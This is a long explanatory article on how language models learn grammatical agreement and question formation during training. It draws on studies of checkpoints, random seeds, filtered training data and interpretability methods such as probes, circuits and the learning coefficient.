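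The circuit kept changing long after step 2,000. Two attention heads controlled the verb early in training, and a third did so later. Yao and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the verb preference. The group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000, and 41 at step 50,000. The group at step 50,000 included 20 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000. Many of the same neurons therefore stayed important while the route from the subject to the verb changed.

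In the finished model, 18 of the roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons, together with a single attention head, were enough to capture most of the agreement behaviour. The same circuit worked for other sentence structures and for real sentences from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for the prospect of a short explanation of agreement, and it suggests that a model trained for longer can be easier to explain than an earlier checkpoint that performs just as well.

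At least one part of the process barely changes during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) patched the activation at the attractor noun at checkpoints throughout training and found a small effect on agreement that was nearly the same at step 256 (0.020) as at the end (0.022).

### When a model knows more than its output shows

A model can have the information it needs for a verb and still choose the wrong one, because the last matrix, which turns the final vector into scores, is learning too. For a final vector h,

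score(are) − score(is) = h · (w_are − w_is)

where w_are and w_is are the rows of that matrix for the two verbs. The preference can change because h changes or because the rows do.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's final vector and output matrix separately by combining the vector from one checkpoint with the matrix from another. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but multiplying the same vector by the matrix from the end of training produced a preference for "are". Linear probes also found the subject's number in the model's final vectors before its own output reflected it.

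He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the last matrix learned. When it learned faster, the right answers appeared sooner after the information became available, with little effect on the final loss. The rest of a model can therefore learn the grammar before the model's output shows it. This could also explain some of the delay between internal structure and ability in other studies, but not why Chen and colleagues' penalty on attention kept BLiMP accuracy down throughout training.

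### Early errors that last

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) studied what models learn wrongly. They trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words, much closer than usual to the amount of language a child encounters. They then tested checkpoints on all 67 sets of BLiMP sentence pairs.

For each set, they compared the average perplexity of the good and bad sentences at the early and late checkpoints. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a sentence. The good sentences had lower perplexity both early and late in 34 sets, and only late in nine others. In the remaining 24, the bad sentences had lower perplexity both times. Manna and colleagues conclude that the model settles many distinctions, correctly or incorrectly, by about step 7,000 of 30,800.

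Their explanation is that the model first learns which words tend to follow which, and that misleading word pairs lead it to prefer the wrong sentence. One set contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that considered only adjacent words would strongly prefer the ungrammatical sentence. Text seen later in training provides evidence against this preference, but the evidence is too weak and comes too late to correct it.

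The 24 sets included agreement across a relative clause, which the explanation fits well. After "The keys that open the cabinet", a model that looks only at the previous word would be expected to choose "lies" instead of the correct "lie".

Manna and colleagues judged by hand whether word pairs would predict the model's preference in each set. They thought 14 of the 24 sets with early errors gave a fair test, and that word pairs predicted the preference in 12 of those. Of the sets the model got right from early on, they thought 30 gave a fair test, and that word pairs predicted the preference in all 30. They knew the results when they made these judgements and had not yet built a word-pair model to check them.

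The count of 24 is also uncertain. At least one of these sets, on irregular plurals, no longer counted as an error by the last few checkpoints. The comparison adds up the perplexities of all the sentences, so a few very unlikely sentences can decide the result. Suppose that in 99 pairs the good sentence has a perplexity of 100 and the bad one 110, and that in one more pair the good sentence has 5,000 and the bad one 1,000. The total is 14,900 for the good sentences and 11,890 for the bad ones, so the set would count as an error even though the model got 99 of the 100 pairs right.

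An error that lasts through a small training run might disappear in a larger one. Pythia-1B did learn agreement across distracting clauses after 4 billion tokens. The OPT results are better evidence of what is hard for a model to learn from limited text than of permanent errors.

### Better predictions and a worse match with readers

People read a word more slowly when it is unexpected, and a language model's probabilities predict some of this slowing. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) studies why models get better at predicting reading times early in training and then often get worse, even as they keep improving at predicting the next word.

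They measured a word's unexpectedness by its surprisal, −log P(word), and fitted two linear models to people's reading times. One used basic facts about the words, and the other also used surprisal. The difference in how well they fit the reading times is the model's score:

score = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

Earlier research found that Pythia's score peaked at about 2 billion tokens, and suggested that this amount of text determined when the peak came. Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, and their scores peaked at very different times. In three of four collections of reading times, the peak came at about the same time as a sudden growth in specialised attention heads. Some of these heads, like those in BERT, followed syntactic links. Others, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences such as "Aunt Sally".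 The fourth collection, which has known errors, did not fit the pattern.

The specialised heads don't seem to be the direct cause. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time and checked whether removing specialised heads improved the match more than removing others. None of the 200 correlations they calculated remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

They also trained two-layer models with a penalty on syntactic attention, as Chen and colleagues had done, or a penalty on copying. The syntactic penalty tended to give a better match with readers at the end of training, while the copying penalty had mixed results. In one collection, the match levelled off or kept improving instead of declining. In the others, it often still declined, but by less. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore suspect that the sudden change alters what the model learns next. For example, models may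 begin to memorise, and predict rare words far better than a human reader could.

The penalised models also had lower BLiMP scores. A model can match reading times better while being worse at grammar, so a researcher comparing models with people may have to use one checkpoint to study reading times and another to study grammar.

### Sudden and gradual change

Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends partly on how it is measured. Suppose the log ratio of a model's probability for "lie" to its probability for "lies" rises steadily from −1 to 1 over 1,000 training steps. On a sentence that requires "lie", the model's accuracy is 0% for the first half of those steps and 100% for the second. According to Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about many reported jumps in ability,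 which looked smooth with continuous measures.

The scoring rule also affects how steep the improvement looks. Very early in training, Pythia always gives singular verbs a higher probability than plural ones. On an equal mix of singular and plural subjects, it would score 50% if each sentence were scored separately, but 0% under Yao and colleagues' rule, which requires both sentences in a pair to be right. Their models scored below 2% until step 512 and mostly above 90% by step 2,000, a much steeper climb than one from 50% to 90%.

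The time axis can have just as large an effect. On a linear axis covering the whole run, Pythia-1B's improvement from 128 million to 4 billion tokens takes up about 1% of the width and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the tokens takes up the same space, it covers about 45% of the distance from 128 million to 286 billion tokens and looks gradual.

Chen and colleagues checked for both problems. They replaced accuracy with the average attention on the correct word and with the relative probability of the good sentence. They also replaced training steps with the distance the weights had moved, in case the jumps came from a brief period of larger weight updates. The jumps remained in every version, which makes them more convincing than most reported jumps.

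No measure can recover what happened between checkpoints. A crosscoder trained on checkpoints from 4 billion and 286 billion tokens can't show whether a feature faded at 5 billion or 250 billion. Other published BERT runs had checkpoints too far apart to show whether syntactic attention or grammatical ability came first. Uneven spacing can also mislead. Manna and colleagues saved checkpoints more often at the start of training and defined "early" as the first 30% of checkpoints, so their "early" period covers much less than 30% of training.

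Even with good checkpoints, researchers have to decide what counts as the moment of change. Here are some invented accuracies:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50% | 51% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 92% |

Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest upward bend, at step 3,000. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* used the steepest rise, between steps 3,000 and 4,000. Aoyama and Wilcox took the first checkpoint above a threshold, and a threshold of 85% would give step 5,000. Dating a structure by one rule and an ability by another could therefore put the two in the wrong order. In Manna and colleagues' study, one statistical method put the average change for the nine late-learned sets at step 20,367, and another put it at step 6,994.

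Averages can also hide sudden changes. If a model learned each of BLiMP's 67 sets in a single jump, but at different times, its average score would rise smoothly. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that internal differences between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences developed at different times for different kinds of grammar. Sentences with correct and incorrect irregular participles were distinct early on, while one of two sets on regular subject-verb agreement stayed near chance.

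The overall loss is a still broader average. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that a bump in the loss may come from a batch of gibberish or from the model developing a new ability. It recommends recording the loss on many individual examples at every checkpoint and looking for groups that change together. For agreement, such a group might be all the sentences in which the noun nearest the verb is not its subject.

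## Comparing training runs with different random seeds and different data

Checkpoints show the order of changes within one training run. To find out what caused those changes, researchers can retrain the model with one thing changed, such as the training text, the objective or the random seed. For example, they could delete every sentence like "The keys to the cabinet lie there", where another noun separates the subject from its verb, and see whether a new model still learns to choose "lie" over "lies".

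One training run on each dataset is rarely enough to show whether the data made a difference. Suppose a model trained on the full text gets 84% of agreement pairs right and a model trained with certain sentences removed gets 79%. If five runs on the full text with different seeds range from 77% to 88%, the gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers therefore need to know how much results vary when only the seed changes.

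### Fifty runs of Pythia

To measure this variation, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, in *PolyPythias*. They changed only the seed and kept the training text and settings the same. With the original models, this makes ten runs per size and fifty in all.

Most runs were very similar. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, and information about parts of speech, syntactic links and other properties developed on much the same schedule. Probes began to detect this information at around step 1,000, and it was close to its final level by step 10,000. Two of the ten largest models were exceptions. Their loss jumped suddenly and their accuracy dropped. A researcher who studied only one of those two would have had a misleading picture of Pythia.

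Individual answers varied more than average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between runs settled at about 0.5. If each run spreads its answers evenly over four options, two runs agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models can have nearly the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. These were science questions, so they don't show how much the models' grammar varied.

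### Two rules that fit the same sentences

The best-studied case of variation in grammar is English question formation. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If the sentence has two auxiliaries, the speaker has to pick the right one. A learner could follow a word-order rule (move the first auxiliary) or a structural rule (move the auxiliary of the main clause):

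| Statement | Word-order rule | Structural rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

English follows the structural rule, but the first statement fits both rules. Tom McCoy and colleagues built a training set in which all the questions are like the first one or simpler. They also trained the model to copy statements, including some like the second, but left out the questions formed from those statements. They then tested the model on the missing questions. A model that has learned the structural rule scores 100%, and one that has learned the word-order rule scores 0%. The score shows the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some generalisations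 over others that fit the same data.

A companion task does the same for verb agreement. The model puts past-tense sentences into the present, and all its training examples fit both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun". For example, the training set might include "The keys to the cabinets are here" and the test set "The keys to the cabinet are here".

### Opposite rules from the same data

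Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on several versions of these tasks, using 50 seeds for each version. Every model was perfect on new examples of the kinds it had practised. Accuracy on the held-out questions varied widely between seeds, and in some runs it kept swinging up and down. Qin and colleagues measured these swings every 2,000 steps:

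instability = average of |accuracy now − accuracy 2,000 steps earlier|

If a run's accuracy goes from 20% to 80% to 30% to 90%, it changes by 60, 50 and 60 points, so its instability is the average, about 57 points. The runs with stable accuracy all ended at 100% or 0%, so each had settled on one of the two rules. With some mixtures of training sentences, stable runs ended at both extremes. Two models with the same data and perfect training scores could therefore form questions by different rules, and an average accuracy of 50% across seeds would describe neither model.

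The sentences that the models were trained to copy largely determined which rule they learned. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". When the training set had no sentences like this, none of the 50 runs learned the structural rule. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, most runs learned it, although the training set still had no questions that required it.

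The agreement task gave a similar result. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, like "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", most models did worse than chance on sentences with a prepositional phrase, like "The keys to the cabinet are here". When 50% were centre-embedded, most models handled them correctly. Centre-embedded sentences therefore seem to help a model learn agreement across prepositional phrases too. This fits the finding that Pythia-70m's circuits for the two structures overlap.

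The variety of the copied sentences also affected what models learned. With fewer than five different sentence structures, models applied the structural rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With five to 20, training was often unstable, and with 50 or more, most runs settled on a rule.

These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, but seeds can also matter for models first trained on ordinary language. Saphra's *Interpreting Training* describes text classifiers that learned different shortcuts when only the seed of their final training stage changed.

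### Linking structure to behaviour across runs

In a single model that forms questions correctly, a researcher might find an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary. The head may have nothing to do with the model's rule for forming questions, and models with the wrong rule might have one too. The researcher can check by comparing many training runs. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra argues that if a structure and a behaviour occur together across many random seeds, with everything else the same, they are probably linked.

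Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on 79 question-formation models that differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked for heads in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of their attention just before the question began, in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. They then used the presence of such a head to predict which rule the model would apply to the held-out questions. Their precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 work out to these counts:

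| | Mostly structural rule | Mostly word-order rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

About 76% of the models with the head mostly followed the structural rule, compared with 40% of those without it. The link is modest, and guessing "structural" for every model would be right for 53 of the 79, or 67%.

Li and colleagues then disabled these heads by making their attention uniform or replacing it with its average. This changed accuracy on the held-out questions by less than one percentage point on average. The heads are a sign that a model applies the rule, but there is no evidence that it needs them to do so.

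A type of attention head can be more common in models that follow a rule and still interfere with that rule. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to judge whether brackets were balanced, using examples that fitted both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule. The string "))((" satisfies only the counting rule. Two types of attention head were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Disabling one type made the models follow the nesting rule less closely, as expected, but disabling the other made them follow it more closely.

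The bracket models also show why runs should differ only in the factor being compared. They varied in depth and weight decay (a training setting) as well as in seed. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule or had these heads, so a correlation between the heads and the rule across all 270 models could partly reflect depth. The settings alone were better than the heads at predicting which rule a new model would learn (AUC 0.95 against 0.85). For combinations of settings absent from the predictor's training data, the settings were almost useless (0.54), but the heads still helped (0.73).

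### Changing what the model has to predict

Several early studies found that transformers usually learned to form questions using a rule based on word order. Murty and colleagues (2023) found that transformers could learn the rule based on sentence structure after very long training. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed that these studies had trained their models on different objectives.

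An example from the training set has 21 tokens: ten for the statement (including the full stop), one marker that asks for a question, and ten for the question. A language model learns to predict all of them:

loss = −sum over i from 1 to 21 of log P(token i | earlier tokens)

The early studies used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which has the same form but sums over only tokens 12 to 21. The model receives the statement and learns to predict only the question.

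Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on familiar kinds of sentences, but only language modelling gave consistently high accuracy on the held-out kinds. It averaged about 75% on English questions, with some seeds at 100% and others much lower. They also tried many model sizes for the other objectives, and the best alternative was a 12-layer transformer that predicted only the question, one token at a time. It averaged 60%, with three of its five seeds perfect. An older recurrent network also learned the structural rule with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective, so the effect is not limited to transformers.

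Their explanation is that a model that must predict every word benefits from a compact description of whole sentences, and that sentence structure provides one. They tested this by writing two small grammars for sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims". In one the verb agrees with its subject, and in the other with the most recent noun. They scored each by

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood

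leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The prior is higher for grammars with fewer rules and categories, and the likelihood measures how well the grammar fits the training sentences. For a set with 120 sentence types, the scores were as follows, with numbers closer to zero being better:

| Grammar | Number of rules | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree with the subject | 38 | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
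| Agree with the nearest noun | 63 | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |

The nearest-noun grammar fits the data slightly better but needs many more rules, so the structural grammar scores better overall. Transformers trained on these sentences also learned to make verbs agree with the subject. On a smaller set of 12 sentence types, a trivial grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other scored better than both, and the transformers followed neither rule more often than the other.

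Two datasets and a few grammars are not enough to establish that transformers trade off simplicity against fit in this way. But the account does predict Qin and colleagues' finding that models need varied sentences to learn a general rule.

A model that ends up following either the structural rule or the word-order rule may still contain the other. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that scored 30% on the held-out questions and searched for attention heads to switch off. Removing one set of heads raised the score to 100%, and removing another lowered it to 0%. The search used 100 of the held-out examples, but it failed on networks with random weights, so it did not create the rules by itself. Both sets remained detectable for most of training. When the researchers added 10,000 training questions that only the structural rule could explain, they could no longer find heads that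 implemented the word-order rule.

Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change the architecture. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the question test to networks with a stack, a kind of memory suited to nested structures. In Li and colleagues' bracket task, every LSTM tended to follow the nesting rule, while 24% of the transformers followed the counting rule perfectly.

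### Removing sentences from natural text

Artificial sentences give researchers full control over the evidence, but they are far simpler than ordinary text. Other experiments start with natural text and filter it.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this for agreement in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*. They filtered Wikipedia text by removing every sentence in which a noun phrase came between a subject and its verb, along with deeply nested sentences. They trained GPT-2-sized models first on English, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on filtered English. In one condition, the text for the first stage was also filtered. In the other, half of its sentences were of the kinds removed by the filter. They then tested the models on English sentence pairs with attractors, like the running example. Guessing scores 50% on this test.

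| First language | First text filtered | First text with the removed kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The models learned almost nothing about agreement in sentences that separate subject from verb when their training data contained no such sentences. Adding these sentences raised English accuracy by 5.5 points to 61.5%, which is still poor. Each training stage used only 50 million tokens, repeated eight times, and the researchers froze the transformer's layers during the second stage.

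Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave every English word a new token number in the second stage, so the grammar stayed the same but the vocabulary appeared new to the model. The benefit of the first stage fell to 0.8 points. When 1,000 tokens kept their numbers, the benefit returned to 5.8 points. The model could reuse what it had learned about agreement only if some of the words were familiar. The grammatical features shared across languages in large multilingual models may also depend on overlap in vocabulary, though this experiment is too small to show it.

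In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) removed much less from their training text, which resembled what a child might hear or read. For question formation, they deleted only the sentences that directly favoured the structural rule over the word-order rule, about 0.2% of the total. GPT-2-style models trained on 10 million words scored 55.7% without these sentences and 55.0% with them. Models trained on 50 million words scored 53.8% without them and 54.1% with them.

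Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn structural regularities from indirect evidence alone. Their results for questions are weak support for this. Removing the direct evidence made no difference, but the models had shown little ability even with it. A score of 55.7% doesn't require any grasp of structure, since a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 60.7% after training on the same 10 million words. The case is stronger for words like "himself" and "herself", which must refer to the right noun. With the direct evidence removed from 50 million words of training data, the transformer scored 65.1% and the four-word model 43.1%.

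Misra and Mahowald had a clearer success in 2024 with the rare English construction in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained transformers on about as much text as a child encounters, after deleting every example of the construction. The models still scored it higher than versions with the words in the wrong order. Also deleting related phrases such as "a few days" made the models worse at this, which suggests that they had learned the rare pattern partly from more common ones.

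Filtering the training text makes such results more informative than a test of a finished model. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) point out that when the training text contains nothing like the test sentences, a correct answer cannot come from a memorised pattern. But researchers have to decide which sentences count as similar. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sentences they classed as indirect evidence may have provided important cues.

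### Languages that people could not learn

Some critics of language models compare them to epicycles, the circles on circles that ancient astronomers used to describe planets' paths. With enough circles, an astronomer could fit almost any path, so a good fit revealed little about how planets move. If neural networks can learn any pattern equally easily, their success with English may reveal just as little about how language works.

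In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on altered English text. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words. In others they changed agreement by putting verbs in their basic form and adding a separate marker for singular or plural. The marker came directly after the verb in one version and four words later in another. No known human language places a grammatical marker by counting words.

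GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered languages, and it learned the marker best when it was next to the verb. Kallini and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the experiment did not compare counting with sentence structure. The marker next to the verb was easy to place without using either, so distance alone might explain the difference. A fairer comparison would put the marker equally far away in both languages, at a place fixed by counting words in one and by the end of a phrase in the other. Another problem is that even a perfect learner would predict some of the shuffled languages less well than English, because random shuffling destroys information about which word comes next.

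Replications in other languages have had conflicting results. Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the original. *Anything Goes?* (2025), also led by Xiulin Yang, covered 12 languages and found that GPT-2 could mostly tell real languages from their altered versions, though some altered languages were easier for it than some real ones.

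The two studies differ partly in what they require of a model. The weaker requirement is that an altered version of Italian be harder for the model than Italian, and the stronger is that every impossible language be harder than every real one. The stronger requirement is difficult to meet even for a learner with human-like preferences, because real languages differ in how predictable their text is. The evidence so far suggests that GPT-2 has a weak preference for natural word orders, which depends on how the language is altered. Futrell and Mahowald regard the question of which languages models can learn well as a research programme on the models' inductive bias, and not as a reason for linguists to ignore them.

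### From small models to current ones

Nearly all these experiments are small because of the cost of training. Qin and colleagues' question models had about 19 million weights, and most of the studies on natural text used GPT-2's smallest design, with about 124 million. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million so that they had enough compute for more seeds and checkpoints. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 7 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens needs about 12 times as much as their largest. Madaan and colleagues trained ten such models in 2024 but did not release the checkpoints. Saphra says companies that share large models rarely provide more than one run.

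Some evidence suggests that findings carry over between model sizes. In PolyPythias, linguistic information grew in almost the same way at every size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But the largest model is only about 30 times the size of the smallest, and current systems are far larger. Li and colleagues expect random variation and individual attention heads to matter less in large models, which would make it harder to link a structure to a behaviour by comparing seeds.

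Small models may also lack the ability that researchers want to explain. On Yang and colleagues' question test, their standard transformers trained on child-like text scored between 52% and 56%, the original GPT-2 scored 78.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90%. If a model never learns the rule, removing sentences from its training data cannot show which sentences another model learned it from.

Repeating the experiment at full scale would require very accurate filtering as well as money. If 0.2% of a billion training sentences directly support the structural rule, a filter that caught 99% of those two million sentences would still leave 20,000. A model that still learned the rule might have learned it from those.

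## Whether training history explains more than the final weights

Studying how a model was trained requires checkpoints, training runs with several random seeds, or retraining on altered text, and any of these takes more resources than examining one finished model. Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who skip this work are likely to misinterpret what they find in the finished weights. Others hold that explaining the finished weights should be enough, because those weights produce the text. Which view is right depends largely on what one wants to explain.

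### The comparison with evolution

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step. The remark echoes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution.

Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a generous host. The bird came to look like a victim only after Darwin asked how such habits evolved. Saphra thinks researchers tell similar stories about neurons and attention heads. A structure in a finished model may be left over from earlier in training, like the human tailbone from evolution, or it may be a side effect of learning something else.

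Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that attends from "cabinet" back to "keys". The head might carry the plural signal that leads the model to predict "lie". Or it might have carried that signal early in training, and another head now carries it instead.

Switching off an attention head may not show what it normally does. Saphra argues that a head can interact strongly with the rest of the model, so disabling it may cause damage largely unrelated to its usual role. The altered activations may also be unlike any the model normally produces, which can make its output erratic. Replacing them with activations copied from a real run reduces the second problem but not the first. She recommends also checking when the head's behavior emerged in training, because a structure and the ability it supports should appear at about the same time. In BERT, for example, attention between syntactically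 linked words appeared shortly before grammatical accuracy rose.

Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. But the models in one cluster might have been learning more slowly and still moving towards the other. Checkpoints helped address this question by showing that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some models did move to the better cluster.

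She asks researchers only to repeat their analysis on a few earlier checkpoints, and accepts that a finished model is enough for simple claims, such as which words activate a neuron. She also says that causal claims, even those about training, need interventions.

### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

Saphra's main example of a misleading structure comes from image recognition networks. Some neurons in these networks respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats, and seem essential for recognising it. But she told Quanta that a network performs better if researchers prevent such neurons from developing.

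The original study is more qualified. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how strongly each neuron favours one class:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers added a penalty on average selectivity to the training loss and trained each version from 20 random seeds.

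| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | Divided by 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |

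Accuracy improved in only one of the three networks, and only when the penalty reduced selectivity without removing it. Saphra's broader point still holds, since all three networks didn't need much of the selectivity they had learned. Rewarding selectivity made all three worse.

In a follow-up study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why the neurons develop at all. They tracked a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 passes over the ImageNet collection. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start lowered the network's final accuracy, while introducing the same penalty after the first pass did almost no harm. The neurons do seem to be left over from early training, but preventing them from forming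 made this network less accurate. A mild penalty made little difference, so the two studies may conflict less than they appear to.

Experiments on finished networks had already suggested that these neurons were not very important. In the early and middle layers of the trained ResNet-50, switching off the most selective neurons did less damage than switching off random ones. The final weights were therefore a fair guide to what the neurons did at the end of training, but could not show that they had been useful earlier. Leavitt and Morcos make the general point that removing a neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop it.

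Both studies examined only image classifiers. They also don't show that readable neurons are unimportant, because a neuron can have low selectivity and still have a clear label. For example, a neuron that detects fur would respond to cats, dogs and bears.

### Short code and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a different reason for studying training. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. People understand the code well enough to teach it and adapt it to new problems, while nobody understands the weights in this way. They suggest that someone who did could write a program to build a working network without training.

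Lillicrap and Kording expect a trained network's weights to be hard to summarise because the world the network learns about is hard to summarise. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. No one has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Much of what people know is also arbitrary. No general principle would tell anyone that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often carry them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which are compact, and treating what the network learned from its data as mostly impossible to summarise. They acknowledge that someone may still find a compact way to describe trained networks.

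Grammatical agreement may be simple enough to explain from the final weights alone. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues captured most of the agreement behaviour with 18 neurons and one attention head.

The training recipe is short only if it leaves out the data. Pythia-1B's billion or so weights take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its roughly 300 billion training tokens take up about 600 gigabytes at the same rate. The code alone contains nothing about English verbs, since the same code could train a model on Japanese. Even the code and data together may not determine the result. Qin and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seeds, and some learned opposite rules for forming questions.

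### Measuring complexity during training

Some researchers want a mathematical theory of how structures form in a model during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this field to embryology and suggests that how abilities form may be a more fundamental question than what they are once training ends.

One branch of the field uses singular learning theory, which deals with models in which many different weights compute the same function. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum is roughly

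volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

If a model with two weights has loss w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower λ means that the weights can vary more without affecting performance, so the model is effectively simpler.

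Researchers estimate the coefficient λ at successive checkpoints and look for sudden changes. In a two-layer transformer, they used a version of λ for individual attention heads to group heads with similar roles, which led them to discover a new circuit. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have so far identified sudden changes only after training and matched them to events they already knew about. They have not predicted one. Because λ is just a number, a jump might show that Pythia's internal structure had changed, but researchers would need a probe or a circuit to find out whether the change involved verbs.

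### The case for the finished model

If two different training runs ended with the same weights, the two models would give "lie" the same probability after any given text. A complete account of how the weights produce that probability can therefore leave out the training history. People also tend to explain events by their most immediate causes, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, because a full causal account would be too long to be useful.

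Different training histories may often lead to similar representations. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks with different starting weights, designs and even kinds of data develop similar representations, and that the similarity grows as the networks improve. If so, researchers can ignore many accidents of a particular training run. Simon, Kunin and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

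Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson from such regularities in *Position*, which Saphra co-wrote. They cite work showing that a mechanism can last through training while the neurons that carry it out change. An explanation that names particular neurons is then too detailed, and researchers can find the right level of detail only by comparing checkpoints and runs. This is a good argument for anyone who wants to explain language models in general, but it matters less to someone who needs to know why one model made an error.

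Studies of training also rely on the methods used on finished models. The 2025 review lists probing across checkpoints and tracking circuits as they change among its developmental methods. A probe can find syntax that a model does not use, and the same problem can recur at every checkpoint.

The best-understood case of a mechanism forming during training depended on an analysis of the final weights. Small networks that learn modular addition (adding hours on a clock face, for example) first memorise their training examples and much later start to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and co-authors had to work out the trigonometric method that the finished network used before they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They found that the method had been growing steadily long before accuracy on new examples jumped.

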